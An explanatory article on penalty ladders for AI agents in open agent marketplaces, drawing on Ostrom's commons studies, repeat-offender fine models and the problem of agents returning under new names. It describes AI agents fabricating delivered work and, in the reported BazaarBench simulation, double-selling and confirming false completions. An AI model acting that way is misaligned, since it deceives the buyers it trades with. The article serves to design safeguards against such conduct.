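# Graduated sanctions for misbehaving AI agents in open marketplaces

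## What is a sanction ladder, and what is an open marketplace for AI agents?

A sanction ladder is a published series of penalties, called rungs, that grow heavier as a participant's violations become more serious or more numerous. A typical ladder for an online market starts with a warning, followed by the loss of a deposit, a ban from certain activities, a temporary suspension and finally permanent exclusion. The practice is also called graduated sanctions, a phrase best known from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources.

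Companies such as eBay and Amazon have long penalised human traders. AI agents are harder to penalise because an agent's owner can easily copy it, alter it or restart it under another name. A light first penalty protects an honest agent that has made a mistake, but it also lets a dishonest operator get off lightly each time its agent returns under a new name.

### Agents, operators and identities

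An agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that can choose a supplier, agree a price or send a payment in a marketplace without a person approving each step. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and profits from it. Each running copy of an agent is an instance, and a thousand instances can share the same model, instructions and operator.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, define an instance more narrowly, as tied to one user and one history of interaction. This is roughly a single chat session, though even regenerating a reply starts a new instance. They chose a narrow definition because two instances of the same system can behave differently, whether because of different instructions, a hijacking or a malfunction. For a marketplace, it is usually enough to define an instance more loosely as one running copy.

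An identity is the name or number under which an agent trades, together with the record attached to it. Chan and colleagues separate the identifier, which is a unique string, from its attributes, which are any information attached to it, such as past incidents or the deployer's name. Incidents can be recorded at several levels, for example against a single instance, a user, or every copy of a given version of a system. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a good identifier links an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares identifiers to the process IDs of an operating system, which allow an administrator to restrict one program without affecting the others. Penalties need identifiers that can single out a target in the same way. But software does not inherently tie one agent to one identity, so an operator can register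 a single agent under fifty names or run fifty instances under one.

An open marketplace is a market that agents from many operators can join with few or no checks at entry. Inside a single company's system, by contrast, one owner controls every agent and can rewrite any that misbehaves. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists provider, requester, evaluator and broker as roles that agents in an open marketplace may take. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated market that a Microsoft team designed to let any agent find and talk to any other, so as to prevent closed "walled gardens". The most open markets are "permissionless", which *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes as letting agents register and trade freely without authorisation from a central operator.

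### One sale, from search to rating

Suppose a small company runs an agent that sells document translation. A law firm's purchasing agent needs a forty-page lease put from Portuguese into English. The sale might go like this:

1. Discovery. The buyer searches a registry, a public list in which agents describe their services, and compares prices and past ratings. (ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agent identities and feedback, is one basis for such a list.)
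2. Order. The buyer sends the lease, and the translation agent quotes six dollars.
3. Payment. The buyer signs a payment for that amount, and an intermediary checks it.
4. Delivery. The translation agent does the work, collects the money and returns the English text.
5. Rating. The buyer posts a score, which the next customer will read.

Many agents make the payment through x402, an open standard that puts a payment inside an ordinary web request. The server responds with a price, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

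A buyer using x402 pays before seeing the translation. According to Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the facilitator verifies the payment, and the server then does the work, has the payment settled, and returns the result. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the facilitator relays the transfer to the seller and never returns funds. A dissatisfied buyer can leave a bad rating, complain, or hope that the marketplace has some penalty to impose.

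The translation agent usually does what its customers pay for, but on some orders it translates thirty pages, invents ten plausible ones, and bills for forty. A buyer who checks only the opening pages gives it the highest rating.

### How big the market is

Zhang and colleagues report over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026, and more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October. The payment figure comes from a June statement by the chief executive of Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that launched x402, according to The Defiant's *Brian Armstrong Says Coinbase Processes USD1T in Stablecoin Payments Annually*.

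Neither number is a good measure of trade between independent agents. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made over 280 days on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs. They classed 21 per cent of the payments as fictitious, mostly wallets paying themselves. Another 64 per cent moved between wallets linked by a common funder or similar evidence, and could be either faked trade or a payment platform's internal bookkeeping. They could only narrow the value of independent trade to between about $188,000 and $20.3 million. People can inflate the payment count at almost no cost to themselves because facilitators pay the network fees.

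In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments across three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total and about 26 cents each on average. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like it came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. The estimate may be low because Hodge's tests classify an agent that always pays one fixed price as a script.

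Most of the identities are empty as well. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the ERC-8004 registrations made by mid-May, only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description file and at least one live service.

The sums are small and names are plentiful, so the number of names is a poor guide to how many parties are behind them. Ling and colleagues found that the 112 busiest paying wallets on Base accounted for half of all payments. When they grouped wallets by operator, just three operators accounted for half.

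### What counts as misbehaviour

The plainest violation is non-delivery, in which the seller takes the money and sends nothing, or promises one item to two buyers. False claims are lies about the goods or the seller, such as the ten invented pages. An agent rigs ratings when it buys praise or writes its own through other identities. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as likely members of coordinated campaigns. Collusion is a secret agreement between agents that ought to compete or to check one another, such as several translation sellers agreeing to keep prices high. A false report accuses an innocent party. For example, a buyer can report a good translation as bad to get a refund or hurt a rival. Zhang and colleagues designed their payment system partly to limit the damage from buyers who deliberately leave negative feedback.

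An agent can also malfunction without any intent to deceive. The translation agent's file reader might drop ten pages of a scanned lease, and the language model might fill the gap with fluent text, which would look just like fraud to the buyer.

In simulated markets, AI agents often misbehave without being told to. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated second-hand market of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then had a model under test control 20 of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, which did not encourage cheating, all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. In 15.4 per cent of the deals that the tested sellers had committed to, both sides confirmed completion although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders,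 that share rose to 33.4 per cent, and average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had. The study measured six kinds of failure, but collusion and false reports were not among them.

The simulated platform inflated double selling because it did not reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer, so each seller had to track its own stock. Many real marketplaces for private sellers work like that, but a platform that reserved items automatically would make double selling impossible.

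### The rungs

In research on multi-agent systems, making a violation impossible is called regimentation. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, distinguish it from sanctioning, which leaves the participant free to break the rule and reacts afterwards. They define a sanction as a reaction to the breaking or keeping of a norm, intended mainly to promote compliance. Rewards therefore count as sanctions too, although a ladder contains only penalties.

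They sort sanctions along six dimensions:

- purpose: punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance or enablement
- issuer: a recognised authority (formal) or ordinary members of the community (informal)
- locus: whether the party that applies the sanction also receives it
- mode: direct, like a fine, or indirect, like gossip that puts off future partners
- polarity: positive or negative
- discernability: whether the target is bound to notice

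On five of the six, the rungs of a marketplace ladder are alike. They are formal, negative, direct and noticeable, and one party applies them to another. A bad rating is informal and indirect, since it hurts the seller only through the choices of later buyers, and the seller may never learn which job earned it. What separates the rungs is mainly their purpose. For the translation agent they might look like this:

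| Rung | What happens | Main purpose in the typology |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The marketplace tells the operator which pages the agent invented and what has to change | Guidance |
| Forfeited bond | The operator loses money that it deposited in advance | Punishment |
| Role ban | The agent may still buy, but may not sell translations | Incapacitation |
| Suspension | The agent may not trade at all for 30 days | Incapacitation |
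| Permanent exclusion | The identity may never trade again | Incapacitation without an end date |

The bottom row fits awkwardly because Nardin and colleagues define incapacitation as a restriction for a bounded period, although the legal theories they survey allow it to be permanent. Their examples come from an imagined electricity market, where a regulator can fine a supplier between 1 and 5 per cent of its monthly profit or bar a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days.

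In an example from the same market, three neighbours pool their solar power to earn a better price, but the pool falls short because one of them, Mary, has neglected to service her panels. John has dealt with her before and lets it pass as an exception. Joseph has no such experience, so he follows what others usually do and tells people that she is unreliable. They react differently to the same fault because only John has past dealings with Mary to judge by. A sanction ladder turns John's kind of judgement into a published rule, under which the penalty depends on what a party has done before. This works only if the marketplace can tell that it is dealing with the same party.

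### Deterrence, containment and repair

A penalty can serve three purposes, which sometimes call for different rungs of the ladder. Deterrence makes the expected penalty for a violation outweigh the gain, both for the offender and for others who are watching. Containment limits the harm an agent can do, whether or not it responds to incentives. Repair changes the agent so that it is less likely to offend again. Nardin and colleagues find nearly the same division in legal theory, where the purposes are called deterrence, incapacitation and reform. The corresponding categories in their own typology are punishment, incapacitation and guidance.

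Which purpose matters most depends on why the ten pages were false. If the operator told the agent to pad its work, deterrence is the right tool, because the operator can weigh the loss of a bond against the extra income. If the file reader is broken, the threat of a fine may push the operator to test the software sooner, but it does not fix the current order. Buyers need the agent to stop selling immediately, and the operator needs a precise account of the fault. For a suspected malfunction, a marketplace can use quarantine, a temporary restriction that does not count as an offence. The language model may also have learned to invent text when it cannot complete a task, without the operator's knowledge. In that case, a fine works only if the operator can find the behaviour and correct it through training or instructions.

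A single rung of the ladder often serves several purposes. A 30-day suspension costs the operator income, protects buyers for a month and gives the operator time to fix the agent. A warning doesn't protect buyers, because a dangerous agent can keep selling after the operator is warned. The usual argument for starting with a mild sanction rests on the assumptions that a first offence is probably minor or accidental and that the marketplace will recognise a second offence as a repeat.

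Identities that are easy to replace undermine the latter assumption. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. A Sybil attack means using many identities at once while appearing to be many independent parties. The main defence against whitewashing is the re-entry cost, which consists of the fees, waiting time and good ratings an operator loses when it abandons a sanctioned identity and starts again. If the translation company can register a new seller for a few cents and win customers the same afternoon, it loses only those few cents and that afternoon when it is permanently excluded, and it receives only a first warning the next time it delivers invented pages.

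## Why start with light penalties, and does the human evidence support it?

The case for light first penalties rests mainly on studies of farmers and villagers who could not take on new identities. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined common-pool resources, meaning pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that many people use and that overuse can ruin. She collected cases from Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines in which the users had made and enforced their own rules, in one region for at least 550 years. These cases contradicted what scholars had often assumed, that only state control or private ownership could save such resources. All the arrangements shared seven features, and the larger ones shared an eighth. Ostrom called these features design principles.

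The fifth principle is graduated sanctions. Other users, or officials accountable to them, are likely to penalize people who break the rules according to "the seriousness and context of the offense". Marketplaces with graduated sanctions usually raise the penalty for both more serious and repeated violations, but evidence for one kind of escalation doesn't always support the other.

### Fines in Castellón and in Japanese villages

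In the irrigated farmland around Castellón, in eastern Spain, farmers took turns drawing water from the canals, and guards watched for anyone who took it out of turn. The two surviving books of fines record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42 per cent of the cases involved attempts to get water illegally, and most of the others involved damage such as a flooded road. About two-thirds of the offenders appear only once in a year's book, but 12 per cent of the repeat offenders appear more than five times.

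The rules allowed high fines, but officials usually charged a few pennies at most. According to the historian Thomas Glick, whose work Ostrom draws on, the amount varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the farmer's ability to pay. He does not list previous offences as a factor, so Castellón is better evidence for light penalties than for penalties that rise with repeat offences.

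Compliance was nevertheless high. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had 25 chances a year to take water out of turn. The books record about 200 thefts against those 25,000 chances, or 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some, but even if they missed three thefts for every one they caught, the rate would be a little over 3 per cent.

The Japanese villages had something much closer to a modern ladder. Margaret McKean studied three of them, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, where households shared mountain land that supplied timber, thatch and fodder. The land was closed for most of the year. Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled it on horseback in pairs. The written codes set out escalating penalties that took account of the offender's past behaviour:

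- For an occasional offence, the detective demanded cash and sake on the spot, and kept both.
- The village confiscated whatever the offender had cut, along with the tools and the horse, and returned the tools and horse only for a fine.
- Fines ran from very low to extremely high, depending on the seriousness of the offence and how quickly the offender made amends.
- In the worst cases, the village ostracised or banished the offender.

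The detectives also used discretion. One detective in Hirano found thirty people cutting poles on closed land, including the heads of leading households. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village punished them by asking for a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. A rule based only on the number of intruders or their previous offences would not have taken into account that they were disputing the headman's decision.

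### Why a small fine can be enough

Ostrom explains the light penalties with the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance", which Levi applied to taxpayers. Most people pay without anyone forcing them each time, but they know that the state can punish those it catches. They keep paying only while they believe that others pay too, because nobody wants to be the "sucker" who follows the rules while everyone else cheats.

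If farmers think this way, a penalty does more than punish the offender. When a guard catches someone stealing water, the theft stops, and the thief learns that other thieves are likely to get caught too, which makes it safer to obey in future. The neighbours hear about it, so the offender also loses some reputation. This may be enough for someone who normally keeps the rules and broke them once in an emergency. Adding a heavy fine could make that person resentful and less willing to comply later. The neighbours who decide the penalty also know that they may one day face an emergency themselves.

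Repeated violations threaten everyone else's reason to comply, so Ostrom expects users to respond to them with a higher penalty, both to stop the offender and to discourage others from doing the same. A light first penalty therefore depends on people being able to see who has offended before, and on heavier penalties for those who offend again.

Many theoretical models of the time assumed that a single breach would lead all the other players to stop cooperating for good. Ostrom found nothing like this in the field. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village was stealing wood from the commons. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the trouble to pass, and the commons survived. In another village, Shiwa, a drought made water so scarce that a single broken dike could have ruined other farmers. All the adult men patrolled the dikes every night,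 watching one another, until the drought ended. Tolerance made sense where one violation did little harm. By the same reasoning, a marketplace can be more patient with an agent that sells six-dollar translations than with one that holds its clients' money.

Light penalties may also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Van der Weele (2012), in *The signaling power of sanctions in social dilemmas*, models a society of egoists and conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to. If the authorities know better than the public how many egoists there are, a low penalty can be the best choice because it suggests that there are few, which encourages trust. This argument holds only if egoists really are few. On the agent registries where most reviewers look like members of coordinated campaigns, a low penalty would falsely reassure buyers.

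### What the villages had in common

The communities in Ostrom's cases were unusually stable. Families farmed the same plots for years and expected their grandchildren to inherit them. Each Japanese village kept a record of its households, and a household could not split in two without permission. Because access to the commons went to households, this rule prevented something like a Sybil attack, in which a family would gain a second share by calling itself two families.

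Watching one another also took little effort, because a farmer waiting for water was already near the canal and could see whether the neighbour upstream closed the gate on time. The guards worked for the farmers, who could dismiss them for slacking. In the Spanish and Japanese systems, guards or accusers kept part of what offenders paid.

Leaving was hard because a farmer who fell out with the irrigation community could not take the land elsewhere. In the Philippines, where groups of farmers built and maintained irrigation works together, the by-laws usually allowed the group to suspend or expel a member and confiscate the member's land. Reputation carried over into other parts of life, so a water thief might find it harder to borrow a tool or make a bargain. Members were also fairly similar in wealth, skills and background.

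An open marketplace for AI agents has few of these features. Software can keep longer and more exact records than the scribes of Castellón could, but each record is tied to a name that the agent's operator can abandon.

Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and did not claim that they were necessary for success. She had also chosen the cases because they had lasted, so we cannot tell from them whether communities that collapsed had started with light penalties too.

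### Comparing successes with failures

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tackled this problem by including failures. They gathered 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and coded 77 separate cases from them. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. Only 36 cases gave clear enough information about both success and graduated sanctions:

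| | Graduated sanctions | No graduated sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 13 | 4 |
| Failed | 7 | 12 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded in 13 of 20 cases (65 per cent), compared with 4 of 16 (25 per cent) for those without them. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019). The correlation is 0.40, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, and the reviewers call the principle "moderately well supported". Success correlated much more strongly, at 0.79, with having monitors who belong or answer to the community. Such monitors were present in 27 of 29 successful cases and 1 of 9 failures.

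These figures cannot separate the effect of graduated sanctions from that of good community management. A group that trusts its leaders and meets regularly may be more likely both to write sensible penalties and to save its forest. Having graduated sanctions in the rules was clearly not enough. In one comparison that Cox and colleagues cite, three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had them, but only the successful one applied them strictly. They also cite research from the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, where people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water rather than imposing penalties. Strong family and work ties did much to maintain cooperation there, and an anonymous marketplace could not count on such ties.

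Longer historical records give the principle less support. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, studied the written rules of 24 long-lived commons, 10 in the Netherlands, 7 in Spain and 7 in England. Only 42 per cent of rule-making in the Dutch commons involved a penalty, compared with 45 per cent in the Spanish and 79 per cent in the English. The share of graduated sanctions was 7 per cent in the Dutch commons, 1 per cent in the Spanish and zero in the English.

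Where graduated sanctions did exist, they could rise quickly. In 1621, the Dutch common of Exel charged 6 stuivers for each sheep above a member's quota and twice that for a second offence, and left the penalty for a third open. In 1806, a person who collected manure illegally at Raalterwoold paid 2 gulden the first time, 6 the second, and 12 for the third and every later offence. At Coevorden, an owner who put unbranded animals on the common paid 1 daalder, then another if the animals were still unbranded eight days after a warning, and then lost the animals. Graduated sanctions also applied to serious matters, not just minor ones. A quarter of Coevorden's dealt with three urgent dangers to crops and livestock: unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses, and neglected fences and ditches.

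The conflict with Ostrom is smaller than it first appears. De Moor and colleagues count separately the penalties that varied with the circumstances or the offender's position, which made up 27 per cent in Spain. Ostrom's phrase about seriousness and context would cover many of these. Rule books also leave out informal penalties and show only what officials could charge, whereas officials in Castellón were lenient in what they actually charged. And since all 24 commons lasted a long time, we can't tell from the study whether penalties that rose with each repeat offence helped the few that had them. The study does show that communities could last for centuries without writing such penalties down.

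### Experiments and models of cooperation

An experiment can avoid the problem that well-run communities choose their own rules. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2023) compared graduated and strict sanctioning in a laboratory game where players shared a resource they could overuse. Under graduated sanctioning, a player's penalty depended on how often that player had broken the rules before. The experimenters imposed the type of penalty in some versions, and the players chose it in others. Graduated sanctioning supported cooperation better than strict sanctioning in the long term. There was only partial evidence that letting players choose the penalty helps.

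This is the most direct support for penalties that rise with repetition. However, it comes from a game in which the organisers knew each player's history, and that condition is the hardest to meet in an open marketplace.

Differences between people are another reason to use graduated penalties. Iwasa and Lee (2013) conclude from a model that graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous. Suppose one marketplace operator would fix a faulty agent after a warning, while another pads every order and would stop only at a penalty of $50. Warning both would not stop the second, and fining both $50 would take money from the first for no benefit. If all operators were alike, the marketplace could find the one penalty that worked and use it every time. Graduated penalties do not always emerge in models, however. In simulations by Zosh, they appeared under some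 conditions, but policy makers who could redistribute the fines moved to draconian penalties.

### Why economists disagree about raising the fine

George Stigler set out the standard economic argument for making penalties grow with the gravity of the offence, called marginal deterrence, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, the thief might as well steal five thousand. Likewise, if a marketplace permanently excludes a translation agent for inventing one page of a forty-page translation, the agent's operator has no reason to keep it from inventing all forty. A lighter penalty for the lesser offence lets the marketplace punish the greater one more severely.

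Stigler's argument does not show that a second invented page should carry a heavier penalty than the first. Legal systems generally do punish repeat offenders more severely (Dana 2001, *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*), but economic theory "has had a hard time rationalizing the practice" (Miceli 2013, *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*).

Limited wealth is one reason not to start with light penalties. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, considers people with limited wealth who can commit an offence twice, so a larger first fine leaves less for the second. The government wants to deter both offences while catching as few people as possible, since catching people is costly. In this setting, the best fine falls with the number of offences. Emons (2002), in *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, goes further and finds that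 the offender should lose everything for the first offence and nothing for the second.

A small calculation makes this less strange. Suppose an operator has $100 to lose and cheats on two orders, and that audits catch each act of cheating with probability p. The operator pays a fine F₁ when first caught and F₂ when caught again. On the first order, the expected fine is pF₁. On the second, the operator pays F₂ if the first audit also caught the cheating and F₁ if it did not, which gives p[pF₂ + (1 − p)F₁]. The total is

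p(2 − p)F₁ + p²F₂.

If p is 20 per cent, this comes to 0.36F₁ + 0.04F₂. Each dollar of the first fine costs a cheat 36 cents on average, while each dollar of the second costs only 4 cents, because few cheats get caught twice.

| Schedule | First fine | Second fine | Average cost of cheating twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | $20 | $80 | $10.40 |
| Flat | $50 | $50 | $20.00 |
| Falling | $80 | $20 | $29.60 |
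| All at once | $100 | $0 | $36.00 |

In the model, an offender can lose only money. A marketplace can also exclude an agent, which takes away future income and need not come out of the same $100. That weakens the case for imposing the whole penalty on the first offence, as long as exclusion actually keeps the operator out.

The answer changes again if law-abiding people can commit the offence by accident, as in Emons (2007), *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*. The best schedule still has falling fines if the gain from the offence is small, but it has rising fines if the gain is large. Rising fines "make being honest more attractive" without making a life of crime less attractive. If audits catch every offence, an operator who cheats twice loses $100 whether the fines are $20 and then $80 or the other way round. An honest operator whose software fails on 5 per cent of orders expects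 to lose about $2.15 over two orders under the rising schedule, and about $7.85 under the falling one.

Economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reached a different compromise in 1998, using another two-period model. Someone who offends in both periods pays the maximum fine each time. Only someone who behaves in the first period and offends in the second gets a discount. In a marketplace, an established seller with a clean record would get some leniency and a newcomer would get none, whereas the usual ladder gives every newcomer a warning.

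Other assumptions favour escalation. Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, shows that it can be optimal if offenders learn to avoid detection. An operator might discover that audits sample only the first ten pages. If the chance of being caught halves, the fine has to double to have the same expected cost. Miceli assumes that the authorities do not know how much an offender gains. If an operator cheats again after a $20 fine, the fine was probably too low. Miceli derives conditions under which rising penalties minimise costs and the authorities would still want to impose them when the time came.

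One model can support several policies. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* has four cases. In one, it may be best to punish repeat offenders more severely, in another less severely, and in the other two the penalty should not change. Endres and Rundshagen (2016), in *Optimal Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, find that the best penalties depend considerably on the time horizon. When the game ends after a known number of rounds, either rising or falling penalties may be best. They regard a game with no fixed end as more appropriate, and it also looks more like a marketplace, where no operator knows which order will be the last. The design of a real penalty ladder should therefore not rest on the two-offence models alone.

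Experimental evidence also supports falling fines. *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* reports that they reduced risky behaviour more effectively than rising fines, even after controlling for the size of the fine a person faced at each decision. People seemed to consider future penalties as well as the current one. Past convictions also deterred them, even though a conviction did not change their chance of being caught again.

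This appears to contradict van Klingeren and Buskens, but the two experiments test different situations. In the resource game, players depend on one another, and a penalty can affect their willingness to cooperate. The test of falling fines is closer to a private gamble on getting caught. An operator who deliberately pads translations is making that kind of gamble, so there is a good case for a heavy early penalty. An operator with a broken file reader is more like the farmer who usually keeps the rules. But after one bad translation, a marketplace may not know which kind of operator it is dealing with.

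### What a second offence reveals

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 translation agents, of which 50, or 5 per cent, are dishonest. Each audit checks one order. It flags a dishonest agent 40 per cent of the time, because dishonest agents don't cheat on every order and auditors miss some invented pages. It flags an honest agent 2 per cent of the time, because honest agents have accidents and auditors make mistakes.

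After auditing each agent once, the marketplace has flagged 20 dishonest agents and 19 honest ones. A single flag therefore raises the chance that an agent is dishonest from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent. If the marketplace excluded every flagged agent, nearly half of those excluded would be honest.

Now it audits the 39 flagged agents again. On average it flags 8 of the 20 dishonest agents and 0.38 of the 19 honest ones. Two flags in two audits make dishonesty about 95 per cent likely. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A flag is 20 times as likely for a dishonest agent as for an honest one, so each flag multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 20:

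1 to 19 → 20 to 19 → 400 to 19.

Whether a 51 per cent chance of dishonesty justifies exclusion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If excluding an honest agent does four times as much harm as keeping a dishonest one, exclusion is justified only when that chance is above 80 per cent. It takes two flags to pass that threshold, so the marketplace can warn the agent or hold back some of its payments after the first flag and exclude it after the second. The penalty rises because the evidence is stronger, even if the second offence is no worse than the first.

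Waiting for a second flag leaves many dishonest agents in the market. Of the 20 dishonest agents with one flag, 12 pass the second audit and stay, and another 30 were not flagged in the first. Clean audits are weaker evidence than flags, because a dishonest agent passes 60 per cent of the time. After one flag, it takes about six clean audits to bring the probability that an agent is dishonest back to roughly 5 per cent. Under these assumptions, a ladder that erased a warning after one good order would be far too forgiving.

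The calculation also assumes that an honest agent's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for software. A broken file reader, for example, may drop pages from every scanned lease it receives. Suppose an honest agent with one flag has a 50 per cent chance of another because nobody has fixed the fault. The second audit would then flag 9.5 honest agents on average along with the 8 dishonest ones, so an agent with two flags would be only about 46 per cent likely to be dishonest. The marketplace would have learned almost nothing about intent from the second flag. A warning that describes the fault and leaves time for repair makes the next flag more informative, although an agent that keeps producing false pages needs containment whatever the cause.

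The result also depends on what share of agents are dishonest to begin with. If the share is 1 per cent, one flag raises the chance that an agent is dishonest to about 17 per cent, and a second raises it to about 80 per cent. If the share is 20 per cent, a single flag raises the chance to 83 per cent, and the marketplace in this example could reasonably exclude the agent after that first flag.

All of this depends on the marketplace attaching both flags to the same party. If an operator drops an identity after its first flag and registers another, the marketplace's estimate falls from 51 per cent back to 5 per cent.

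## What happens when an excluded agent can return under a new name?

Economists studied disposable names long before there were AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation can survive online when people can change their names at will. They cite a newspaper report of a woman who claimed to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members discovered her deception, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banished her, she joined another.

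"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) finds that a good deal of cooperation can survive when participants can return under new names, but only if newcomers who have done nothing wrong are treated worse than established members.

### A market where names are free

Friedman and Resnick model a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round. If both partners cooperate, each earns 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can look up the full record of any name, but a cheat who takes a new name looks exactly like a genuine newcomer.

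When names are permanent, a very mild penalty is enough to deter cheating. Players cheat anyone who cheated in the previous round, cooperate with everybody else, and forgive the offender after one round. A cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating is not worthwhile unless the cheater is likely to leave before then.

When new names are free, a cheat can take the extra 1, register again and be treated as a newcomer. In theory, the players could keep everyone honest by threatening to stop cooperating forever once anyone cheats, but a single typing error, or one person who enjoys causing trouble, would then end all cooperation. A shorter collective punishment fails too, because in a large market somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

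A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" does work. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them part of the time. If 10 per cent of players leave each round, so that the average player stays for ten rounds, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. A veteran who cheats and returns under a new name can then expect the same treatment. Dues take milder forms in real markets. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first.

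The dues reduce the average payoff per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5 per cent when a tenth of the players leave each round and 11 per cent when a fifth do. Over a career, each player loses roughly half the value of one honest trade. This loss matters most where careers are short.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better if the market is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and fewer than 30 per cent of players leave each round. Because a cheat can always return as a newcomer, veterans must on average do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating once. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to move value from newcomers to veterans. Two players earn 2 in total if they cooperate, 1 if a veteran cheats a newcomer, and nothing if they cheat each other.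 A market could also mistreat newcomers only after a round in which somebody had cheated. This would spare many newcomers in a small group but few in a large market, where almost every round contains at least one violation.

By the same reasoning, restricting newcomers to small orders is more wasteful than making them sell at a discount, because the restriction prevents useful trade while the discount only moves money to the buyer. This conclusion depends on a model in which reputation motivates players but reveals nothing about their skill. But a new translation agent may also be incompetent or broken, in which case a limit on order size would contain the damage in a way that a discount would not.

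### Entry fees and names issued once

A marketplace can collect dues openly by charging for each name. A fee only transfers money, whereas a deliberately tedious registration process wastes everyone's time. But a single fee has to suit everybody. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market where the average player stays for ten rounds and money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. If an honest trade is worth 1, a fee of about 1.1 is enough to stop a poor player from cheating and registering again, but stopping a rich one takes about 111. A poor player, who can expect to earn only 10 in the market in total, would stay out at that higher fee. Among operators of AI agents, the rich player might be a well-funded fraud ring and the poor one a two-person translation firm.

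Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single, irreplaceable name for each marketplace or community, with no visible link to the person's legal identity. People could still trade under ordinary names, but others would distrust anyone who did, so honest traders would choose irreplaceable ones. The mild one-round penalty would then work again, and dues for newcomers would be unnecessary.

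A cryptographic technique called a blind signature can keep the issuer from learning who uses which name. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope:

1. The applicant writes the new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside.
2. The issuer checks the signature and confirms that this person has not applied before.
3. The issuer signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter.
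4. The applicant takes out the letter and shows it to other traders as proof.

The issuer might still guess an applicant's new name by watching which name appears just after an application, so a cautious applicant would wait before using it. A cheat could also borrow other people's identities to apply several times. For AI agents, the rule would have to be one name per operator, but an operator may be a company that can set up more companies to get more names.

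The issuer also has to decide how much of the internet one name should cover. If a name covers every auction site instead of only one, a bad record on one site also counts on the others. But a broad name also lets others connect activities that the owner has good reason to keep separate.

### Strangers on file-sharing networks

File-sharing networks gave researchers a practical reason to study whitewashing because users could change identity very easily. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) cites measurements of one such network, Gnutella, where the share of users who shared no files rose from about 70 per cent in 2000 to 85 per cent by 2005.

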